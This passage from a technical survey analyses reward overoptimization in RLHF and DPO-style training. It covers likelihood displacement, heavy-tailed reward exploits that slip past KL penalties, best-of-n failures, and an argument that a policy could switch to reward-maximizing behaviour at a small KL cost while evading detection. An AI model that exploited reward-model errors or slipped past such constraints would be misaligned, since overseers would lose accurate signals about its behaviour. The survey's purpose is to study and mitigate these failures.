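Longer summaries explain only part of the problem. DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its data, so the researchers also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length penalty. The penalty changed the frontier of win rate against KL but did not remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. At low KL divergences, the penalized model did worse than the ordinary one. Smaller models relied more on length. Length alone predicted the implicit reward much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones.

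DPO and SLiC produced similar declines with Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The decline was therefore not specific to Pythia or to summarization.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A developer who uses DPO has two convenient measures of progress, the loss on held-out comparisons and the share of those comparisons that the implicit reward ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that neither predicted the win rate well. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both, and it disappeared among models of the same size.

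Preference comparisons test whether the policy assigns a suitable margin to two existing responses, but users see what the policy generates, which may resemble neither. A policy can get better at ranking such pairs while moving probability to bad responses that appear in no comparison.

The loss is also an unreliable measure of how far the policy has moved. It depends on the product of β and the margin Δ, so halving β and doubling Δ leaves it unchanged. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows this with Qwen3-4B and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Two runs used different values of β, with the learning rate scaled in proportion to 1/β. From the first epoch on, their validation losses agreed to three decimal places, but the run with the smaller β had 3.3 to 3.9 times the KL divergence of the other.

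As with PPO, early stopping therefore needs people or an independent model to judge responses from several checkpoints, which removes some of the simplicity that makes direct methods attractive. The judging also has to start early, because a team that saves its first checkpoint at the end of an epoch may already have missed the peak.

### What the loss leaves undetermined

The losses constrain only the differences between listed responses. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a prompt that has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The dataset contains two contradictory comparisons, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. If Δ is the margin of y₁ over y₂, the total DPO loss is

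−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ).

This is smallest when Δ = 0. If the reference policy gives all three responses equal probability, any policy that makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely achieves the minimum.

| Probability of y₁, y₂, y₃ | Average DPO loss | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.693 | 0.99 |
| 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 (limit) | 0.693 | 1.10 |

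The dataset contains no information about y₃, yet a policy that always answers y₃ fits it as well as one that never does. Changing β does not affect the fit, because β multiplies a margin of zero.

An explicit KL penalty would distinguish between these policies. If a reward model gave all three responses the same score, the reference policy would be the single best policy under the penalized objective, and the policy in every other row would score lower by β times its KL divergence from the reference. The derivation of DPO is correct, but it assumes that the data determine the reward of every response. Here they determine only that y₁ and y₂ have equal rewards. A policy that always answers y₃ is optimal for a reward function that scores y₃ infinitely higher than the other two, and no comparison in the data rules out that reward function.

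The problem can also occur without contradictory labels. In an earlier example by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, the data also cover only two of three responses. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two responses but does not constrain the probability of the third. With β = 1 and a consistent preference for y₁, the policies (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99) both have zero loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the best policy is unique if the data cover every response that the reference policy can give. No real dataset comes close to this, because a prompt has an astronomical number of possible responses and the data usually include only two.

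Where the remaining probability goes therefore depends not only on the loss but also on the starting policy, the optimizer and the side effects of shared network parameters.

Rafailov and colleagues tested this in practice with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps. They fine-tuned it on three of the 27 possible sequences, then trained it on a single comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. Repeated DPO runs distributed the probability differently, as expected if many policies fit the data. Using a single comparison exaggerates the shortage of data, so the experiment is better evidence that the failure can occur than of how large it is in a language model.

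### Why preferred responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report the effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses also fell on a test set.

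The loss permits this because it depends only on the margin. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10, and training reduces y_w to 0.05 and y_l to 0.001. The margin rises from 0 to

log(0.05/0.10) − log(0.001/0.10) ≈ −0.69 + 4.61 = 3.91 nats,

so the loss falls even though the preferred response is half as likely as before. The lost probability, nearly 0.15, goes to responses that the comparison does not mention.

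One explanation for why training behaves this way is that responses resemble each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test of one DPO step on a single comparison. The preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but responses similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. With many comparisons, an update that makes one rejected response less likely may also make a similar preferred response less likely.

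Supervised fine-tuning gives a simpler reason to expect a fall. Developers often train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses before they start DPO. If it imitates them well, the preferred responses are distributed roughly like samples from π_ref, and

average of log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This is the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. It is zero when training starts and positive once the policy has moved in any direction, so the average log-probability of the preferred responses has to fall. It may need to fall somewhat for the policy to improve, since a policy that writes better summaries than those in the dataset must give the dataset's summaries less probability.

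Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rate against how far the probability of the preferred responses had fallen. The win rate improved at first as the probability fell, and declined only after the fall passed a certain point. A falling probability alone is therefore a poor signal to stop training.

*Unintentional Unalignment* calls a fall in the preferred response's probability benign when the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones, including responses with the opposite meaning. For example, if the preferred answer to a dangerous request is "No", a shift to "I can't help with that" would be harmless, but a shift to "Yes" would defeat the purpose of training. The catastrophic kind can occur even when training uses one prompt and single-token responses, so it doesn't require long responses or conflicts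 between prompts.

### Sampling from the current policy

PPO can correct a shift of probability to an unlisted response. As y₃ becomes more likely, the policy starts to generate it, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies to it. If the score is low, the next update makes y₃ less likely again. The reward model may overrate y₃, in which case PPO exploits the error, but PPO still evaluates the current policy's outputs during training, which DPO in its usual form does not.

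Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, use an approximation to show how this weakens the restraint in DPO. Close to the reference policy, where Δ is small,

−log σ(βΔ) ≈ log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8.

Minimizing the middle term raises the margin, and the squared term limits the increase. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of Δ² is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the squared term works like a KL penalty. If they come from a fixed dataset, this match holds only near the reference policy. Further away, part of the squared term's gradient lowers the probability of both responses in the pair, which moves probability to other responses. In an example with four responses, the gradients of the squared term and the KL divergence pointed in nearly the same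 direction when β was large, but sometimes in opposing directions when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured how much sampling from the current policy helps. The main experiments used the IPO loss. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed set of comparisons. In online training, the current policy generated two responses, and a proxy preference model trained on the same fixed comparisons picked the better one. Most policies and proxies had 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model judged the results.

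Online and offline training both overoptimized on all four datasets, which covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. But online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on every dataset. The setup favoured offline training, because Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for it but only one setting for online training. The gap shrank slowly as policies grew, but it did not close even at 11 billion parameters.

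Ranking accuracy again did not predict quality. Offline policies learned to rank 60% to 70% of the fixed comparisons correctly. Online policies stayed just below 50% but wrote better responses. Both kinds of training made the preferred responses in the fixed dataset less likely, but offline training lowered their likelihood much more.

On most datasets, the advantage of online training comes mainly from when the policy sees each comparison, rather than from seeing more varied responses. To test the effect of variety, the researchers saved every comparison from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. The policy learned from exactly the same responses and labels as in the online run, yet on most datasets it did little better than with the original offline data. On the general chat dataset, it came close to online training. Replaying the comparisons in their original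 order reproduces the online run, so the remaining difference comes from timing. A comparison seems to help most when the policy is currently likely to give one of the responses in it.

Adding y₃ to the dataset would remove the ambiguity in the three-response example, but the shuffled data show that including more responses isn't always enough. High-quality responses weren't enough either. Offline training on pairs written by the final online policies, which had very high win rates, improved the starting policy only slightly. Pairs in which at least one response came from the starting policy worked better.

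Developers can get part of the benefit without fully online training. Tang and colleagues found that lightly shuffling the data did no harm, so the data need only be recent. A team could repeatedly generate a batch of responses, label them and run DPO on the result. Sampling and labelling take extra computation, and an automatic labeller reintroduces a model that the policy can exploit. In these experiments, the proxy preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data, and performance under online training also declined after its peak.

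### Weighting and ensembles for fixed data

Importance weighting tries to imitate online training without new samples. The method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, IS-DPO, multiplies the loss for each comparison by

[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

with a cap to stop a few comparisons from dominating. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count for more. If both responses have become a tenth as likely as they were under the reference policy, the pair's weight drops to 0.01.

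Llama-3.2-3B was trained for two epochs in a summarization experiment with a gold reward model. With the weak setting β = 0.01, DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off, at a distance d of about 5.5, or 30 nats. The only other method to avoid the decline was χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as "akin to the early stopping phenomenon". As training lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset, their weights shrink and the updates get smaller. The method therefore uses likelihood displacement to slow training, and it needs no evaluation set to decide when. But the weights contain no information about responses missing from the dataset. If probability has already moved to a bad response outside the dataset, small weights slow further changes but don't reverse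 the shift.

IS-DPO's gains over DPO on other tasks were modest. After one epoch of training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, IS-DPO won 6.3% of comparisons, DPO 5.8% and χPO 6.9%. All the methods were trained for the full epoch with β = 0.05, so these figures do not show whether DPO would have matched IS-DPO if stopped at its best checkpoint.

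Another option is to update the reference model during training. The variant TR-DPO does this because the loss flattens as the margins grow, according to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). This resembles the reference resets that improved PPO's summaries, although a fixed dataset still provides no feedback on the policy's new responses.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) uses disagreement between policies to detect responses that the data do not support. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a small add-on to the language model on each. To generate text, PEPO scores each response by the lowest probability any of the resulting policies gives it, after an adjustment for scale.

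An example with two policies and four responses shows why this can help. Suppose the policies give probabilities of (0.3, 0.1, 0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.6). They agree about the first two responses, which appear in the data, but each has moved most of its probability to a different response outside the data. Ignoring the scale adjustment, taking the lower probability for each response gives (0.3, 0.1, 0, 0), which rescales to (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0), so the responses outside the data get zero probability. If both policies had moved probability to the same bad response, it would have remained, as shared errors do in an ensemble of reward models.

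PEPO consistently beat DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also performed well on Yi-34B, which is far larger than the models in the 2024 studies. But generation is slower, because several policies have to score each response. The exact sampling procedure draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others, so it needs more attempts when the policies differ.

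## When a small KL divergence still permits large errors

PPO's KL penalty covers the policy's own responses, including those that appear in no comparison. But the cost of making a rare response much more likely can be tiny, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose training raises the total probability of some set of responses from q to p and scales all the others down equally. Then

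KL = p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

Raising the probability of a set of responses from one in a million to one in a hundred makes them 10,000 times as likely but adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. This raises the average proxy reward by 0.02 if those responses score 2 points above average, and by 10 if they score 1,000 points above average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when extreme scores can make a KL penalty fail in this way. It models the proxy reward as V + X, where V is a response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the proxy reward's tail, meaning how quickly very high scores become rare among the reference policy's responses.

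### High reward at almost no KL

Let Q(t) be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t. The reward is heavy-tailed if e^(kt) · Q(t) grows without limit for every positive k, which means Q(t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Student t and log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some distribution has an average reward above the target and stays within the limit. They also prove that if the reward is light-tailed, limiting KL limits the average reward too, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as KL does.

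The proof of the heavy-tailed theorem constructs such a distribution. Shift the scores so that the reference policy's average is zero, and choose a constant c and a threshold t. Multiply the probabilities of all scores above t by the same factor, so that they add up to c/t, and scale the rest down. Scores above t contribute more than (c/t) · t = c to the average, and for large t the other scores contribute almost nothing. The average reward therefore stays at least about c. For large t, the KL divergence is at most about

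(c/t) · log(1/Q(t)) = c · [−log Q(t)]/t.

With a heavy tail, −log Q(t) grows more slowly than t, so this KL divergence tends to zero as t increases. It tends to c with the exponential tail Q(t) = e^(−t), and keeps growing with a normal tail.

The following numbers are for a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and c = 1. The last column shows the highest possible average reward at the same KL divergence if the reward were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

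| t | Reference probability above t | New probability above t | Average reward | KL (nats) | Highest average if normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 1.47 |
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.081 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 1.50 | 0.013 | 0.28 |

The average settles at 1.5 rather than 1 because scores above t average about 1.5t in this distribution. For a normal reward with standard deviation s, the largest possible gain is s · √(2 · KL). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves a bound proportional to √KL for any reward whose tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's.

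The average can also grow while KL shrinks. If scores above t get a total probability of 1/t^0.8, the average is 6.0 and the KL divergence is 0.056 nats at t = 1,000. At t = 1,000,000, the average is 24 and the KL divergence is 0.0005 nats. Chi-squared divergence is a stronger constraint here, since it grows from about 9 in the top row of the table to about 907 in the bottom row.

The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. Scaling up the probability of every complete response that scores above t gives a new distribution over texts, and some token-by-token policy produces that distribution. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the reference policy has nearly the same average utility as the reference. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while the responses are, on average, no better than before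 training.

Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning that all the benefit of optimization is lost. The theorem doesn't imply that responses become worse than the reference policy's. A larger β doesn't help either. *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, the forum version of the work, points out that the penalized objective has no maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed. In the formula for π_opt, the normalizing constant Z would be infinite for every β.

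### When light-tailed error is harmless

Kwa and colleagues also prove a reassuring result. If utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formula for π_opt gives a short explanation. It multiplies each reference probability by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

When V and X are independent, the factor exp(X/β) changes only the distribution of the error. Utility has the same distribution as it would with a perfect proxy, so a weaker penalty always gives higher utility. This holds only if Z is finite at every β, as it is when V and X are both normal. If each also has variance 1, the average utility is 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β², so average utility equals the distance d and keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

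Heavy-tailed error is also a problem when selection replaces a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, average utility returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Extreme scores are then almost always due to extreme errors, so they provide almost no information about utility.

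The same pattern appeared in simulations of best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. Utility kept rising when the error was normally distributed. When the error was log-normal or Student t, utility rose at first, but in five of six combinations it began to fall at an n of around 100 to 1,000.

Large errors are possible even when the proxy and the goal are highly correlated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an error that follows a power law. They suggest that selecting less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation. That fraction is 48% for ρ = 0.9 and still 14% for ρ = 0.99.

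### Why unbiased error is not enough

Independence is a strong assumption, and an apparently mild substitute for it fails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when utility lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of utility, and its error is light-tailed.

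If the error had a variance of 4 everywhere, selecting for a high proxy reward would raise utility without limit. That benefit disappears if the proxy is perfect outside the middle range of utility. Only responses in that range then have errors, so a very high score almost certainly comes from one of them with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility as 0, but it should be 1, because a very high score within the middle range most likely comes from a response at the upper end. Utility still stops growing with this correction.

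The outcome is worse if errors vary most among bad responses. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove that when the error is normally distributed and its spread depends on utility, best-of-n sampling eventually selects responses from the utility level with the widest spread. The log-probability of reaching a very high score s is roughly −s²/(2σ²), where σ is the spread of the error. Differences in utility change it only in proportion to s, so for large s differences in spread matter more. If the spread is widest at low utility, best-of-n eventually yields lower utility than random selection. In one simulated case where utility fell, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

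When answers are simply right or wrong, the size of n at which this happens has a convenient approximation. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

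n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)].

With means 1 point apart and standard deviations that differ by 0.4, this gives n ≈ 23. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, n is about 3,000. The approximation gives the crossover, not the exact peak in accuracy, but a small change in spread can move the problem from an ordinary number of samples to one that few developers would use.

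Errors that are heavy-tailed and also depend on the goal can do even more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error with a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but with heavier tails where the goal is worse. Selecting ever higher proxy values then drives the goal towards minus infinity. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), large errors mostly occur where the goal is low, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Within that family of examples, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the weight of the tail alone.

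### The tails of public reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. An outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because a language model is a much more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

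Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was about −1,340. Consider a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence is approximately

0.01 × (1339.70 − 4.61) = 13.35 nats,

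where 4.61 is −log 0.01. (The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign on the 1339.70 term, but its total is right.) The average reward rises by only 0.01 × 2.57, or about 0.026. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only the top one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses. The exploit that the search found is therefore a very poor use of a KL budget.

These measurements are evidence against a severe heavy-tail problem in the two models, but they can't rule one out. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and a heavy tail may appear only in very large samples. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with Student t error and 30 degrees of freedom, utility was still rising at n = 512, although it must eventually return to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues also measured the tail of the whole reward, not of the error. A light-tailed reward usually implies a light-tailed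 error, but utility and error could both have heavy tails that cancel.

Later work mostly agrees that today's reward models are not obviously heavy-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, say that open models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. For one set of experiments, they had to make rewards heavy-tailed artificially. They also obtained heavy-tailed rewards by attacking reward models with chosen tokens, so a light tail on ordinary text doesn't guarantee one under attack. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses per prompt, and found that harmful tails were rare and occurred only in code generation.

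If reward models are light-tailed, something other than heavy-tailed error must explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and utility. Responses with very high error may have features that the reward model scores highly and people dislike, so selecting for error directly lowers utility. This fits the earlier three-response examples, where the rewards are bounded and the damage comes from a single bad response with a high score. The explanation is a conjecture, and Kwa and colleagues mention two alternatives. A better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors that the open ones lack.

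### Whether training would find these policies

The heavy-tailed theorem proves that a policy exists, but it does not prove that PPO would find it. In the last row of the Student t table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold about once in 900 million samples, and ordinary training has to sample such a response before it can reinforce it. Kwa and colleagues think that under a fixed penalty both the reward and the KL divergence would probably become large, which could allow utility to rise too.

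They are more worried about training that holds KL near a fixed target. Suppose a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits earn enormous rewards, lowering the quality of ordinary responses to make the exploits more extreme reduces reward only slightly, whereas exploiting less often reduces it a lot. They therefore expect utility to end near its starting value, though they argue this informally and don't prove it.

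A reader of the forum version objected that developers could catch responses with rewards high enough to change the policy, because they would be outliers during training. The post had originally said that it could be impossible to distinguish such a policy from the reference policy by watching its actions, and the reply conceded that "difficult" was more accurate. The remaining concern was about future training methods that optimize better or work in ways people can't observe. The objection is strong for current methods, since a developer who logs the highest reward in each batch would see a score of 1,000 among scores that normally stay below 10.

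PPO can fail in a similar way when the extreme rewards are easy to find. Kwa and colleagues treated a reward model's score as true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B on the total, adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses repeated the word a huge number of times, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that an adaptive KL penalty doesn't reliably stop the failure, although the researchers built the exploit into the reward.

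Clipping the reward would have prevented that result. If no response can score above some maximum, the average can't either, and the theorem about unlimited reward no longer applies. Every language model has a limit on response length, so it has finitely many possible responses and its rewards are always bounded. The theorem therefore matters in practice only if the largest rewards are enormous compared with ordinary ones. Clipping also discards useful information when true outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading system trained on clipped rewards could receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

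### Bounded rewards with a small average error

Even when the reward is bounded, a KL-penalized policy can still perform badly if it is trained on a reward model that is accurate on average. Suppose ordinary responses have true and proxy rewards of 0. One bad response has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of 5, and the reference policy produces it with probability 0.0001. The average absolute error over the reference policy's responses is only 0.0006.

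The formula for π_opt multiplies the relative probability of the bad response by exp(5/β). With β = 1, the optimal policy produces the bad response 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.5, it produces it 69% of the time, at a KL divergence of 5.7 nats, and the average true reward falls from almost 0 to −0.69. To keep the response rare at β = 0.1, its reference probability would have to be far below e^(−50) (about 2 × 10⁻²²). No test set drawn from the reference policy could confirm a probability that low. Both the average error and the reference policy's coverage of high-scoring responses matter.

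*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* constructs a case with two possible outputs in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looks predictive in training. A larger KL coefficient β would limit the damage in such cases, but a developer can't choose a safe value from the average error alone.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference policy is safe. In practice, it is a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this model doesn't ensure that a policy stays close to human behavior.

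KL divergences don't combine like ordinary distances. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator that otherwise matches them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the imitator is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of zero from it. Yet the policy's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it gives a 1% probability to an action they never take.

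Cohen and colleagues show how a capable policy could exploit this gap. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any explanation of the data so far, and modify it to say that people will switch to maximizing the reward after some event that has never happened before.
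2. The modified explanation fits the past equally well, because the event has not yet occurred. It only needs a slightly longer program to describe the event and the reward-maximizing behaviour.
3. If the extra description takes D bits, the imitator must give the modified explanations at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the originals.
4. Once the event occurs, a policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward-seeking at a total cost of at most about D · log 2 nats.

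With 20 extra bits, the KL divergence would be at most 14 nats, however long the policy continued. More training data helps very slowly, because it rules out only events that have already happened, and simple new ones keep occurring. If near-maximal reward is dangerous, a safe KL limit would have to be quite small.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B. A policy trained with PPO played a teacher and earned a reward of 0 to 1 based on how positive the student's replies were. The base model was both the reference policy and the student. The researchers built a hard limit into the policy, which capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of up to 256 tokens.

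At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. After a few empty turns, the base model also assigned high probability to more of them, so most of the policy's KL divergence came at the start. At 10 nats, the policy did the same less consistently. In GPT-3.5-turbo's comparisons of conversations, the 20-nat policy beat the base model only 11.3% of the time, and the 10-nat policy 15.3% of the time.

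The reward was bounded, so heavy tails did not cause this failure. Longer conversations with the same total KL budget didn't make the behaviour milder, and at 20 nats the share of empty replies grew. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers judge drift by the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. The average can be low even when a single switch in behaviour adds a lot of divergence, if many tokens that add little follow it.

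The experiment shows that a policy can, within a modest KL budget, shift from imitation to a simple pattern that people would rarely follow. A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the reference policy would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent even that often. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because the ideal imitator can't be computed and Mixtral is not explicitly Bayesian. It also doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward.

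Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but changing the reference policy. Where several explanations of human behaviour remain plausible, their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never overestimates how likely people are to take an action, so a limit on KL from the imitator also limits KL from the people. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the system would ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues have no practical way to compute this imitator for a language model, and they hesitate to approximate it with an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic. PEPO uses a similar minimum over several policies in preference training.

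## Replacing KL with chi-squared divergence in preference training

Chi-squared divergence rises steeply when a policy makes a rare response much more likely. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use it to change one line of DPO, and call the resulting method χPO (chi-squared preference optimization). They ask whether a fixed set of comparisons contains too little information to avoid overoptimization, or whether existing methods use the data badly. They prove that χPO can do well on data where DPO fails.

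### Coverage and the transfer of errors

For a fixed prompt, the chi-squared divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1]².

Expanding the square shows that it equals C − 1, where

C(π) = Σ π(y) · π(y)/π_ref(y).

C is the coverage coefficient, the average probability ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy. It equals 1 for the reference policy, and a higher value means worse coverage. If a policy draws only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, C is 10. Making one-in-a-million responses 10,000 times as likely adds only 0.08 nats to KL but about 100 to chi-squared.

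The coefficient matters because it limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let ε be the root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy, so that ε² = Σ π_ref(y) · e(y)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that a sum of products Σ ab is at most √(Σ a²) · √(Σ b²). Setting a = π(y)/√π_ref(y) and b = √π_ref(y) · |e(y)| gives

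Σ π(y) · |e(y)| ≤ √C(π) · ε.

The average error on the new policy's responses is therefore at most √C times the error on reference data. Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so Huang and colleagues apply the inequality to the difference in reward between a response from the new policy and one from the reference policy, which gives essentially the same factor.

In the earlier example, the proxy overrated a bad response by 6 points and the reference policy gave that response with probability 0.0001, so ε is 0.06. The KL-penalized policy that gave this response 69% of the time has a C of about 4,760. The square root of C is about 69, so the bound on the policy's average error is 69 × 0.06 = 4.14, which is also the actual error. Limiting C to 5 would have kept the bad response to about 2% of answers.

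Limiting KL, however tightly, does not give a comparable bound. If the reward model errs only on sufficiently rare responses, its average error can be 1,000ε on responses from a policy just 0.02 nats from the reference policy.

### Why the penalty is a form of pessimism

Pessimism means scoring options lower where the data leave their value uncertain. The inequality shows how to do this for a whole policy. Its average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus ε√C, so a cautious developer could maximize that lower bound. Since a square is never negative, ε√C is at most (β/2) · C + ε²/(2β) for any positive β. The last term is the same for every policy. Maximizing

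L(π) = E[r(y)] − (β/2) · C(π)

therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant.

A short argument shows what this achieves. Let G(π) be a policy's average true reward, let π now be the policy that maximizes L, and let π* be any target policy it might compete with. Then

G(π*) − L(π*) ≤ ε√C(π*) + (β/2) · C(π*), and

L(π) − G(π) ≤ ε√C(π) − (β/2) · C(π) ≤ ε²/(2β).

Because L(π) is at least L(π*), adding the two lines gives

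G(π*) − G(π) ≤ ε√C(π*) + (β/2) · C(π*) + ε²/(2β).

The right-hand side no longer depends on the trained policy's coverage, C(π). Setting β = ε/√C(π*) makes it 2ε√C(π*). With a KL penalty, the second line would contain ε√C(π) − β · KL, and the argument would fail at that step because C(π) can be enormous when KL is tiny, leaving the penalty too small to cancel the coverage term.

The same objective can guide sampling without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a method that draws many responses from the reference policy and selects among them so that the output follows the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty. Unlike ordinary best-of-n, it sets the penalty's strength separately from the number of samples, so drawing more samples doesn't make the output worse.

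### From DPO to χPO

χPO combines both penalties. Its underlying objective is

E[r(y)] − (β/2) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

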